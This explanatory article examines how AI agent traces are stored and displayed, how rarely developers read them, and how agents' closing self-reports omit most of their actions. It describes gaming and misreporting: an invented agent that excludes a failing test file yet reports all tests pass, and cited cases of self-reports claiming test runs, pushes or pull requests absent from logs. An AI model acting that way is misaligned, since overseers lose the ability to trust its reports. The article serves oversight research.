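# Making AI agent traces readable, and getting operators to read them regularly

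## What an agent trace records and how it is shown

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, for example to search the web, edit files, run commands or query a database. The software around the model records each run in a trace. An agent's operators are the people responsible for it, including the developers who build it, the evaluators who test it and the users who give it tasks. They can read the trace to find out what the agent did and where it went wrong. They can instead rely on the agent's closing message or on aggregate figures from many runs, which are quicker to read but leave things out. How much they learn from a trace depends on what the software stored and how the viewer displays it.

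### The parts of a trace

A run begins with standing instructions from the developer and a task from the user. The model reads these and writes a response that either ends the run or requests a tool call, giving the tool's name and arguments. The surrounding software executes the call and appends the result to the text that the model reads next, and the model responds again. *Agent Trajectory Explorer* (Desmond, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle as thought, action and observation, with each thought depending on everything before it. An action and its result make up one step.

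Tracing software stores a run as spans, each of which records the start, end, inputs and outputs of one operation. OpenAI's *Tracing*, the documentation for its agent service, describes a fairly typical set of contents. An agent span holds the agent's name, model and instructions, and the number of tokens it used (tokens are the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text). A generation span holds one model response and the input that produced it. A tool span holds the call, the result when there is one, and details of any error. Every span also has a duration and an outcome status.

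Traces grow quickly. In OpenAI's worked example, a single turn of 1 minute 37 seconds produced 24 spans and 252,468 tokens. Six of its ten tool calls only started, messaged or waited for subagents (agents that the main agent gives part of the task). The other four ran a command, fetched two documents and called a demonstration tool.

Some of the text in a trace comes from the model and some from the software, and a reader who wants to know what happened has to keep them apart. The model writes its messages, any reasoning the provider exposes, and the self-report, which is the closing message where the agent states what it did. The software writes the execution log, which records which tool ran, with which arguments, when, and what it returned. The model composes each command, but the software logs the command it actually passed on, so a logged command is good evidence of what ran, whatever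 the model wrote before or after it. Results need some care too, because a tool can return text that the agent wrote earlier, such as its own notes.

The execution log also has gaps, because software logs only the operations that someone has set it up to log. Tools that run on another machine are a common source of these gaps. Many agents reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains that the agent's side and the server's side produce two unconnected traces unless both pass along a shared identifier.

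### One invented run in four forms

The run below is invented. A small Python library misreads dates written day first, so that 03.04.2026 comes out as 4 March. An operator asks an agent to fix the parser and make sure the tests pass. The agent takes eight steps:

1. It lists the files in the project.
2. It reads the parser, `dates.py`.
3. It reads the parser's tests, `tests/test_dates.py`.
4. It runs the whole test suite: 2 tests fail and 46 pass. Both failures are in `tests/test_dates.py`.
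5. It edits `dates.py`.
6. It runs the tests again with `tests/test_dates.py` excluded: 39 pass.
7. It looks over its changes.
8. It commits them.

The agent then reports that it has fixed the parser and that all tests pass. The tests run at step six did pass, but the nine tests in the excluded file never ran on the new code, so nobody knows whether the whole suite passes.

**Raw JSON.** JSON is a plain-text format of nested names and values. With everything captured, and some technical fields left out, the record of step six might look like this:

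```json
{
  "name": "execute_tool run_command",
  "duration": "3.2s",
  "attributes": {
    "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
    "gen_ai.tool.name": "run_command",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": {
      "command": "pytest -q --ignore=tests/test_dates.py"
    },
    "gen_ai.tool.call.result": {
      "exit_code": 0,
      "output": "39 passed in 2.71s"
    }
  }
}
```

A reader who gets this far can see the exclusion in full. But the run has 18 such records (one for the agent, nine for model responses, eight for tools), and each model response may include the whole message history sent to the model. The test result from step four would then appear six times, once at that step and once in the input of each of the five later responses. Desmond and colleagues built their viewer because they judged this raw form poorly suited to human analysis, which seems right.

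**A tree of spans.** Most tracing software can draw the same records as an outline, with each operation under the one that started it:

```
invoke_agent date-fixer              64.0s
├── (steps 1 to 3: six rows)
├── chat model-x                      4.2s
├── execute_tool run_command          3.6s
├── chat model-x                      9.8s
├── execute_tool edit_file            0.1s
├── chat model-x                      2.9s
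├── execute_tool run_command          3.2s
└── (steps 7 and 8, closing message: five rows)
```

The two test runs have the same name and differ only in their timing. Their names follow the common convention. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommends naming an agent span with the operation followed by the agent's name, and tool spans likewise carry the tool's name but not its arguments. A reader who clicks on the second `run_command` row will find the exclusion in the details panel, but nothing in the row gives a reason to click. Colour may even mislead the reader. If the software marks a failed test run as an error, only the first row turns red, just as it would after a successful repair.

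**A transcript.** A transcript lays the trace out as text in reading order:

```
Step 4    Let me see which tests fail.
          run_command   pytest -q
          2 failed, 46 passed

Step 5    The parser assumes month first. Adding a day-first branch.
          edit_file     dates.py

Step 6    Now I'll check that nothing else broke.
          run_command   pytest -q --ignore=tests/test_dates.py
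          39 passed
```

Here, anyone reading through the steps can see the exclusion and a second clue, the drop from 48 tests to 39. The reader still has to connect step six with step four to know that the excluded file is the one that failed. Viewers often shorten tool calls to a one-line preview, and if the preview stops after `pytest -q`, the reader sees that tests were run but not that a file was excluded.

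**A short summary** might read "Fixed day-first parsing in `dates.py`; all tests pass. 8 steps, 64 seconds, completed." If it is based on the self-report, it leaves out the exclusion, and the reader can't learn of it from the summary. Measuring how much self-reports omit in practice would require recordings of real coding sessions. A model that summarises the whole trace could mention the exclusion, but only if it picks out that detail. Some trace viewers offer summaries whose claims link to the spans behind them. These links make wrong claims easy to check but help less with omissions, because an omitted fact has no link to follow.

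### Why span trees suit long agent runs badly

Span trees come from monitoring web services. One browser request may pass through a dozen programs, and the engineer wants to know which of them was slow or returned an error. The engineer can tell from a duration and an error mark, which both fit in a row of an outline. The data each program handled matters less. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, points out that an engineer can usually fix a slow database query without reading the rows it returned, but debugging a bad model response usually means reading the prompt and the response.

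Step six of the invented run was fast and returned no error, so by the measures a span tree emphasizes, it is among the healthiest rows on the page.

Long traces are even harder to read as a tree. The documentation for Laminar, another commercial trace viewer, mentions traces with thousands of spans and objects that a tree gives them all equal visual weight, including wrappers that only hold other spans, the planning response, and every tool call of every subagent. A reader has to scroll through an outline to reconstruct a sequence of events. Laminar's *Agent traces aren't backend traces. Stop reading them like they are* (2026) argues that the question in debugging an agent is almost always why it called a particular tool at a particular point, and that a tree buries the relevant text in an attribute of the preceding span. Laminar's viewer instead opens on a transcript, leaves out the wrappers,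 and folds each subagent into a card with its task and a preview of its final message.

Laminar sells the alternative and supports it only with argument and screenshots. Desmond and colleagues, who have no such product to sell, reach a similar layout but don't report a test with users either. Experiments with developers are needed to find out whether a particular viewer helps readers. The core argument doesn't depend on the screenshots, because an outline of names and durations can't show a fault that exists only in the text of a command.

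Tree views are still useful for some tasks. Laminar recommends its own for checking which operation started which, debugging a custom integration, and seeing where in the hierarchy time or money was spent. A timeline with a bar for each span is better for looking at time alone, because it shows at a glance whether subagents ran in parallel or one after another.

### The main storage formats

A viewer can only show what the storage format holds, and the two formats that matter most here start from different places.

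OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardises how software reports on its own operation. Its conventions for generative AI set the names of the fields in a span, so that a trace from one tool can be understood in another. A working group has been writing them since April 2024, and they are still changing. Greptime reports changes in every release from version 1.37 to version 1.41, including a complete overhaul of how the chat history is recorded. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that version 1.42.0, in June 2026, moved the generative AI conventions into their own repository, which lets the group work without waiting for the core release cycle. The old address now has only a notice of the move (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the new repository still labels the conventions "Development" and had no official release as of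 21 August 2026.

For someone reading traces, the unsettled names are a nuisance: older logging libraries keep to the old fields by default, so two traces from the same month may not match. The default on content is a bigger problem. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells logging libraries not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because such text is often large and often sensitive. Tool arguments and tool results are opt-in as well. Under these defaults the JSON record of step six shrinks to this:

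```json
{
  "name": "execute_tool run_command",
  "duration": "3.2s",
  "attributes": {
    "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
    "gen_ai.tool.name": "run_command"
  }
}
```

The exclusion was never recorded in this trace, so no viewer can show it. An operator who means to read traces has to turn content capture on before the run. OpenTelemetry offers two ways to do this: store the text on the spans, which suits testing, or store it elsewhere under separate access controls and put a reference on the span, which suits production systems with a lot of traffic or private data.

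Inspect is an open-source framework that the UK's AI Security Institute built for people who test language models, and it keeps the content by default. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes the current format, file version 2. Each log covers one evaluation task and contains its settings, overall results, token use and a list of samples. A sample is one attempt at one problem and includes the messages, the events in order and the score. The default `.eval` file is binary and typically an eighth of the size of the plain JSON alternative, and a viewer can open one sample without loading the rest. Other tools read the format too. For example, Transluce's documentation page *Inspect* explains how to import `.eval` files into Docent, a separate trace viewer.

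These files used to get very large on long runs. Each model call resends the whole history, so a log that stores every call in full stores the earlier messages again each time. If each step adds one message, a run of 8 steps stores 36 messages, and a run of 200 steps stores 20,100. Since version 0.3.206, Inspect stores repeated messages only once and compresses the file better. UK AISI reports files about ten times smaller on typical agent benchmarks, with larger reductions on longer tasks.

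Inspect also lets a program load only the header, which contains the overall scores, or only a short summary of each sample. UK AISI says this is orders of magnitude faster than reading the samples in full. Its example filter opens only the samples that ended in an error. That is a reasonable way to find crashes, but it would miss the date-parser run, which did not crash.

### Missing and unreliable reasoning

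Even with content capture switched on, a trace may omit the reasoning that the model produced before an action. OpenAI gives answer text and tool calls as examples of what its generation spans record, but does not mention reasoning. Wang states that agent spans in the OpenTelemetry conventions make it possible to reconstruct the path of execution but do not expose a model's private reasoning. Since version 1.41, the conventions have included a count of reasoning tokens, so a trace can record that the model produced several thousand tokens of reasoning before step six without including the text of that reasoning.

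Some providers summarize the reasoning instead of returning it in full. This is better than a count, but like a summary of a run, it tends to leave out details such as a passing remark about the failing file.

Even when a trace contains the full text of the model's reasoning, the model wrote that text, and nothing in the storage format checks it against what the model did next. The reasoning on the turn just before a tool call is the best available clue to why the agent made the call, but it may leave out what actually led the model to choose one command over another. Laminar's claim that the answer lies in that reasoning is therefore too strong.

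A reader can settle little this way in the invented run. "Now I'll check that nothing else broke" is a good reason to leave out a file that is known to fail, and a programmer might do the same. The run is misleading because the agent never ran the excluded file afterwards and then reported that all tests pass. A reader can establish both facts from the logged commands and the self-report, without any reasoning text. The trace may not show whether the agent lost track of the exclusion or passed over it for some other reason.

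### What dashboards are for

The word "dashboard" is more useful for a display of figures combined across many runs, such as success rate, cost and delay, than for a trace viewer, which people use to answer different questions. OpenAI, however, calls its trace viewer a dashboard. The OpenTelemetry conventions define standard measures for dashboards, chiefly the duration of each operation and the number of tokens it used. Greptime says these two measures can be used to find which model costs the most, where delays are worst, and how token use is changing over time.

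An operator with ten thousand runs a day needs a dashboard to learn that costs doubled overnight or that one tool began to time out on Tuesday, because no one could read enough traces to find out. A reader also can't tell from a single trace whether the problem in it is common. A sudden change in a dashboard figure is a good reason to open some traces.

Success rates are harder to get right than cost totals, because the software measures cost but somebody has to decide how to judge whether each run succeeded. If that judgement is based on the outcome status, the exit code of the last test run or the agent's closing message, the date-parser run counts as a success, and a thousand runs like it would give a rate of 100 per cent. A stricter check, such as running the full test suite after the agent has finished, would catch this case, but only because the check's author had anticipated the failure.

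Gaps in the data are easy to misread. A November post on OpenTelemetry's *Blog* (2026) points out that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. OpenAI similarly cautions that a blank token count means unknown, not zero.

### Three tests of readability

Designers tend to call a trace viewer readable without saying what a reader can do with it. "Readable" could mean any of three things, and each needs its own test.

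Speed is how long a reader takes to reach a given point in a trace, such as the last test run or the first error. It is easy to measure by timing readers on the same trace in two viewers. But a form can be fast only because it leaves things out. The one-line summary of the date-parser run is the fastest form because it omits most of the trace.

Correct understanding means that the reader has a true account of the run. An experimenter can test this by asking questions with known answers, such as which file the agent changed, which tests ran after the edit, and whether the two failing tests ever passed. A reader of the summary would answer these quickly but incorrectly. The experimenter also needs to score the answers separately from the reader's confidence, since a smooth account can raise confidence without adding knowledge.

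Errors found is the number of real faults that readers notice without being told where to look. Comprehension questions can't replace this measure because they can reveal where the fault is. Asking which tests ran after the edit directs readers to the exclusion, and someone who answers correctly might have missed it when reading unprompted. Testing for errors found requires traces with known faults, either planted by someone or identified beforehand by experts. It also requires some sound traces to count false alarms, since otherwise a reader who objects to everything would get a perfect score. Such a test is slow and expensive to set up, but of the three measures, errors found is the closest to what operators open a trace to do.

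## Interviews and observation: how much of a trace people read

A trace viewer could do well on all three measures and still go unused. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives the fullest account of what developers look at when an agent works for them. It draws on interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers in July and August 2025. All 17 used coding agents at work, 12 of them daily, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers at other firms hesitant to take part. The sample therefore can't show how common any habit is. But the participants were experienced and had generous budgets, so if they skip traces, it is probably not because they don't know their tools.

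### Four forms of oversight

The interviewers asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four kinds of work.

*A priori control* means setting limits before handing over a task, such as by writing a file of standing instructions or listing things the agent must never delete. Some developers spent a lot of time on this and others kept the default settings. In *co-planning*, the developer and agent draft a plan together and split the task into pieces small enough to test separately. *Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent's log or reasoning while it works and stepping in if necessary. *Post hoc review* means checking the result afterwards by reading the changed lines of code, running tests or asking another model to judge.

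Participants rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning, and the few who watched a log only glanced at it. Participants noticed problems from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Two found it unreliable to correct an agent partway through a run, and one of them instead stops the agent, rewrites the prompt and starts again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that small tasks explain much of this. Runs on production code typically took between a few dozen seconds and a minute, so there was little to watch. A few participants let agents run for 15 to 25 minutes, mostly on prototypes.

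Participants talked most about post hoc review, but they mainly described reviewing code, which a developer can do very carefully without ever opening a trace. One developer reads and approves every line an agent writes. If he had reviewed the date-parser run this way, he would have seen the change to `dates.py` but not the excluded tests, because the exclusion was in a command and changed no file.

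### Four shortcuts in later review

Few participants were that thorough all the time. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that developers used to get through post hoc review.

Several developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work. One said that he looks at the plan, objects if he dislikes something, and doesn't care what the agent does in between. Relying on the plan fails when the agent departs from it or when it is too coarse to show the fault. A plan for the date-parser task might have been "fix the parser, run the tests, commit", and the faulty run fits that description. Another developer who relied on plans had seen an agent make an important technical decision and forget it hours later. He responded by writing more detailed specifications, which may make such lapses rarer, but rereading them won't reveal the lapses that remain.

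Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that people could treat the source code as a black box if they could guarantee the tests. He recognised that this condition is hard to meet, and wanted humans to take full responsibility for the test cases. Tests only cover behaviour that somebody thought to check, and sometimes the agent wrote them. The agent may also run fewer tests than the developer assumes, as in the date-parser run.

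As another shortcut, developers skimmed file lists, change summaries, the agent's explanations, or the names and inputs of new functions. One asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. Skimming works for spotting things that look out of place, such as an unneeded function, but it is poor at finding something missing or a mistake inside a function with a sensible name. An agent's diagram of its own code may also repeat a misunderstanding the agent had when it wrote the code.

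Finally, developers trusted the agent when the work was outside their expertise. One accepted its use of a library they had never used. Another shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. A third gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Developers who rely on this kind of trust check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. Agreement between agents helps somewhat, but less if they run on similar models, which can make the same error.

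The agent under review produces the plan, the explanations, the diagram and often the tests, so these shortcuts aren't four independent checks. One misunderstanding can affect all of them.

### Four engineers observed

People may misreport their own habits, so it helps to watch them. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, observed four software engineers at a large company in the Philippines, whose experience ranged from less than one year to more than ten. Each used Cline, a coding agent, to write a script that found a particular Excel workbook and copied data from it. They had no time limit and could scroll back at any time. Afterwards they answered questions about the session without access to the code.

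All four engineers worked hard at the planning stage. Three read back through the conversation carefully, and the fourth skimmed it. Once Cline began writing and running code, two of them looked around the room until it produced a result or a question. They also quickly prompted for the next step while a lot of new text was still on the screen. A third said, "I'm not reading all of that", which gave the paper its title. At the end, the engineers mostly judged the Excel file rather than the code, and one explained, "I trust Cline".

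None of them could say how many functions the script had, and only two could reliably summarise the first one. The function count is weak evidence, since someone can read a script properly without counting its functions. Catalan and colleagues did not track eye movements, and four people doing one small task are too few to establish a rate. Participants may also have read less carefully because nothing important depended on the script, or more carefully because a moderator was in the room.

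Still, the pattern matches the interviews, in which the engineers paid attention to the plan and the result and skipped most of what came between. The one engineer who looked further had noticed inconsistencies in the output and kept prompting until it was right. When the result looks fine, as in the date-parser run, the developer would have no such reason to look further.

### Interruptions and approvals

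Usage data cover many more people, but they record what users typed or clicked, not what they read.

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had opted into logging. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns (a turn is a user's prompt and the agent's work in response). In another 45.7 per cent, they pushed back afterwards with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. They therefore objected about ten times as often between turns as during the agent's work, which fits the interviews, where developers did most of their checking afterwards. This doesn't show that they read traces, because a developer can report a failure after only trying the program. The pushback figure also relies on a language model's classification of the prompts.

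Experienced users let agents run without approval more often, but they also interrupt them more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported on users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

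That is plausible, but an interruption is weak evidence of close monitoring. By Claude's own classification, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of interruptions, which suggests that they were following the work. In 17 per cent, they stopped an agent that was slow, hanging or doing too much, which a user can often notice without reading the trace.

Figures on approvals are more worrying. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests for permission to take an action, and that 25 per cent of interactive sessions begin with these requests switched off. Most of the requests are probably for harmless commands, so an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too. But when Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent, only 13.6 per cent stopped a planted dangerous command. Anthropic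 published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly.

The same users reject 39 per cent of plans, which suggests that they don't approve everything by habit. It is also better to ask people about a plan, because it concerns what they want and comes before the work. A request to run one command, midway through a task they have stopped following, gives them much less to judge.

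### Why people do not read

Length is the most obvious reason. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that agents produce a lot of code, and a trace holds much more than the code. Catalan and colleagues think the stream of plain text overwhelmed the engineers they studied. They propose diagrams and speech as alternatives but didn't test either.

An agent's code can also be hard to read because the developer didn't write it. One participant compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Another spent quite a bit of time changing a font size because she first had to understand the code. A trace has the same problem, since the reader didn't choose the steps or their order.

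When a developer asks an agent to fix one fault, the agent may change other places too, so the developer feels obliged to review everything again. Each correction also lengthens the trace, which leaves more to read every time.

Time pressure can also limit how much people read. One participant said that watching and criticising every step would not scale if he had to move fast. Agents save time partly because their users don't follow each step, so a developer who reads everything loses some of the time saved.

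People also lose track of a task when they step away from it. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) describe the typical case, in which a developer delegates a task, leaves, and comes back to a closing message. By their count, that message refers to only about one in eleven of the agent's actions. To understand the rest, the developer has to reconstruct what the agent was trying to do at each point. This is plausible, but none of these studies measured how long it takes to catch up.

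### The argument that agents push people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem will get worse with use. Their argument has five premises:

1. Agents can make costly or irreversible mistakes. Nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance, and checking only the output misses some errors, so a person has to supervise the run itself.
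2. Supervising a run is very demanding. The person must follow the plan, the tool calls and their results at the agent's speed, and judge each decision as an expert would. Usually the same person is also trying to get their own work done.
3. Current products give supervisors little help. They show information in the form the agent produces it and ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention. People also tend to accept a system's suggestion, especially if they see it before forming their own view.
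4. Long use of automation wears down the skills that supervision needs. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.
5. Careless approvals may end up as training signals. If a company treats approval as success, training could favour plans and summaries that are easy to approve, and people would then scrutinise them even less.

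They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that companies should give human supervisors' needs the same priority as agents' capability.

There is a good case that supervision is hard and poorly supported, and the interviews and approval figures both fit it. The evidence that supervisors lose their skills is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues draw mainly on research into other forms of automation and general use of AI, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Interviewing seventeen people once each can't show a decline over time. The training loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

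The two papers are also not fully independent evidence, because Passi is an author of both and the later one cites the interviews. They differ in tone about the same shortcuts, which Dhanorkar and colleagues call necessary adaptations. Mitchell and colleagues grant that the shortcuts are practical but expect them to lead to "suboptimal control".

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. This is a real difference, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt, and the interviewed developers had already begun to by handing over smaller tasks. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better tools are necessary but not enough to solve the problem, because explanations can mislead and no interface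 fully prevents fatigue after a long session. That seems right, and it is a reason to study reviewing routines as well as trace viewers. Finally, they doubt that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary, partly because users' approval is a poor measure of whether oversight worked.

### The case for selective checking

Leaving a trace unread is sometimes reasonable. If an agent writes one function with known inputs and outputs, and the developer has good tests for it, reading the trace will seldom add much. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the developers' approach as bounded rationality, meaning that people with limited time and attention settle for a check that is good enough. Anthropic similarly argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without approving every action.

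Reading a trace is worthwhile, roughly, when *p* × *d* × *c* is greater than the minutes it takes, where *p* is the probability that a run still contains a fault after passing the quick checks, *d* is the probability that someone reading the trace finds the fault, and *c* is the minutes of work lost if it is missed. If *p* is 1 per cent, *d* is 50 per cent and a missed fault wastes four hours, reading saves 1.2 minutes on average, so a five-minute review isn't worthwhile. If the fault wastes forty hours, reading saves 12 minutes on average, and the same review is worthwhile. These numbers are invented, and the interviews provide no real ones.

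Small tasks and good tests reduce *p*, and working on a prototype reduces *c*. The developers seem to have understood this, since they checked production code much more strictly than demonstrations. Selective checking is harder to justify when the agent wrote the tests, or when the harm wouldn't show up in the tested output, as with a deleted file or leaked data.

Leaving a trace unread is also harder to defend for long runs. Anthropic's median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Baumann and colleagues put the equivalent figure at almost an hour. Dhanorkar and colleagues list their participants' small tasks as a limitation, so their findings don't justify leaving an hour-long run unread.

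### What interviews cannot show

Interviews can't measure how long people spend reading. "Rarely" may mean once a day to one developer and once a month to another. No one compared the answers with records of which traces participants had opened.

Interviews also can't show how many errors people miss, because people can't report what they failed to notice. The developer who shipped the Go feature said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit", but he may have found every fault or none of them. Even an exact record of his reading time wouldn't show how many he found.

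*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists measures that could test whether human approval of an agent's actions is real. They include how long reviewers take to approve, the share of proposals they edit or reject, and the quality of a sample of reviews. Organisations can also plant incorrect proposals among harmless ones, block the incorrect ones from taking effect, and record whether reviewers notice them. The equivalent for trace review would be to log which traces people open and for how long, and also test whether they find the errors.

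## Recorded coding sessions: what the agent's own summary leaves out

A developer who skips the trace usually still reads the agent's self-report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of a coding session the self-report covers. They used a release of Baumann and colleagues' SWE-chat corpus that contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. The developers were working on their own projects, not on benchmark tasks. About 83 per cent of the sessions come from Claude Code, so the results mostly describe one product.

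For each session, the study compares the agent's plan, the execution log and the self-report. The plan is whatever the agent wrote about its next actions, in prose or in a task list.

Prose and tool calls have no common form, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted every planned, logged and reported action into six types: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, managing tasks or subagents, and everything else. A language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) first split the agent's prose into separate intentions and claims.

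### Four measures on a short log

An invented session shows how the measures work. A developer asks for a `--quiet` option in a small command-line program. The agent writes that it will read the code, look up a style guide online, edit the program and run the tests. It then makes ten tool calls:

```
 1   search for "verbose"        read
 2   read cli.py                 read
 3   read README.md              read
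 4   edit cli.py                 write
 5   run tests: 2 fail           execute
 6   read tests/test_cli.py      read
 7   edit tests/test_cli.py      write
 8   run tests: all pass         execute
 9   edit README.md              write
10   commit                      execute
```

Its self-report reads: "Added a `--quiet` option to `cli.py` and documented it in `README.md`. All tests pass."

**Omission** is the share of logged actions that no claim in the self-report refers to:

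omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim ÷ all logged actions)

This self-report makes three claims, about `cli.py`, `README.md` and the tests. Each matches one action, so omission is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

**Recoverability** is how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the self-report alone. A model reads only the self-report and lists the types of action it implies. The score, known as F1, compares that list with the log, type by type:

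recoverability = 2 × (actions in both) ÷ (actions listed + actions logged)

From this self-report the model might list two writes and one execution. The log contains all three, so the score is 2 × 3 ÷ (3 + 10) = 0.46. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

**Divergence** is how far the agent departed from its plan. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of action types that occurs in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed:

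divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ length of plan

The agent planned four steps: read, network, write and execute. The log contains three of them in the planned order, but the agent never used the network, so the divergence is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.

**Repair** is positive when the self-report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log:

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] ÷ length of report

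The self-report's sequence is write, write, execute. The log contains all three in order, but the plan contains only one write and one execution. Repair is (2 − 3)/3 = −0.33, so this self-report is closer to what the agent did than to what it planned.

### How much the self-reports covered

Across 5,115 sessions, agents mentioned an average of about 9.4 per cent of their actions in their self-reports (mean omission 0.906). The median session had 59 actions, and the median self-report had four claims. Mean recoverability was 0.20.

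The counting method limits both figures. A claim can match only one action, so "I updated all twelve handlers" accounts for one edit even if the agent made twelve. With four claims and 59 actions, omission can't fall below 0.93, however well the summary is worded. Recoverability has a similar limit. If the model lists one action per claim, it can score at most 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59) = 0.13. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich knew of this problem and rejected a formula of the same form for the repair measure because of it. The two averages therefore mostly reflect how short self-reports are compared with logs.

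The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Nearly all self-reports are thin, so a developer can't use a thin one as a warning that something went wrong.

Agents often departed from their plans. Mean divergence was 0.36, and agents dropped about 28 per cent of their planned steps. Developers were no more likely to make later corrections in sessions with high divergence, so departing from a plan isn't a fault in itself.

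Self-reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the log. Median repair was exactly zero, and repair was positive in 38.7 per cent of the 2,327 sessions that had all three records. But repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Self-reports were usually closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, and usually closer to the plan when agents departed furthest from it. This is a problem for developers who already treat the plan as an account of the work, because the self-report is most likely to agree with the plan when the plan is least accurate.

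Part of this relationship may be built into the measures, because both use the log. A log with few kinds of action will match both the plan and the self-report poorly, which raises divergence and repair together even if the agent described its work honestly. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the length of all three records, 95 per cent of the effect remained, but a long log can still have little variety. They also point out that the measure compares sequences of action types and can't show that any statement in a self-report is false.

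### The validation that failed

To calculate omission, the researchers matched claims to actions. They used simple rules for claims that named a file or a command. For the rest, a language model compared each claim with the session's actions, producing just over half of the verdicts. To test the model, the researchers hand-coded the claims behind 99 of its verdicts without seeing those verdicts.

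The model and the hand coding agreed on 55 of the 99 claims. That sounds better than it is, because two judges can agree by luck. The model accepted 66 claims and the hand coder accepted 36. If both had accepted claims at random at those rates, they would have agreed about 45 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond that level:

kappa = (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The model's errors mostly favoured the agent. It accepted 37 claims that the hand coder rejected, but rejected only 7 that the hand coder accepted.

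Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3 per cent of claims lacked support. Their hand coding of 99 claims can't replace that estimate, because they sampled the claims evenly across the model's verdicts rather than at random from all claims.

Recoverability, divergence and repair don't depend on this model's verdicts. Divergence and repair depend on the extraction of plans from prose, which was more accurate in a separate check, where 81 per cent of the extracted intentions were really in the text. Omission partly depends on the failed step. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that a lenient judge can only match too many actions, so the true omission would be higher, if anything. They are right about leniency, but the rule of one action per claim pushes measured omission up. "One action in eleven" is better read as a rough description of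 how short self-reports are than as a cautious estimate of what they cover.

### Which omissions matter

Any summary has to leave out most of the steps, because one that mentioned all 59 actions would be about as long as the log, and readers don't need to hear about every file search. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept this, but their omission measure gives every action the same weight. In the `--quiet` session, the agent didn't mention its first search or that it had edited a failing test before the tests passed. Mentioning either one would lower omission from 0.7 to 0.6, although only the edited test would make a sensible developer look again.

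An omission matters if the missing fact would change what the reader does next. Examples include a check that failed or never ran, a change outside the request, and a command that can't be undone. In SWE-chat, 1,148 logged actions (about 0.3 per cent) matched patterns for irreversible commands such as forced pushes and recursive deletions. The study doesn't report how many of these the agents mentioned, which would be more useful than the overall rate.

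The hand-checked claims include examples of the serious cases. In these examples, a push sends changes to a shared copy of the code, and a pull request (PR) is a request for a project to accept them.

| Claim in the self-report | What the log contains | Hand coder's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Twelve actions, all file reads or text searches of test files; no test run | Unsupported |
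| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File reads, three edits and a status check; no push | Unsupported |
| "Created PR #117." | Eleven commands inspecting an automated build, then file reads; no command to create a PR | Unsupported |
| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, three edits, a commit and a push | Supported |
| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | One command that posts the comment | Supported |

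In the first three cases, the important omission is that the agent never took the step its claim implies. A longer self-report wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent could describe all twelve reads and searches and still add that the tests pass. To catch the omission, a reader has to search the log for a test run and find none.

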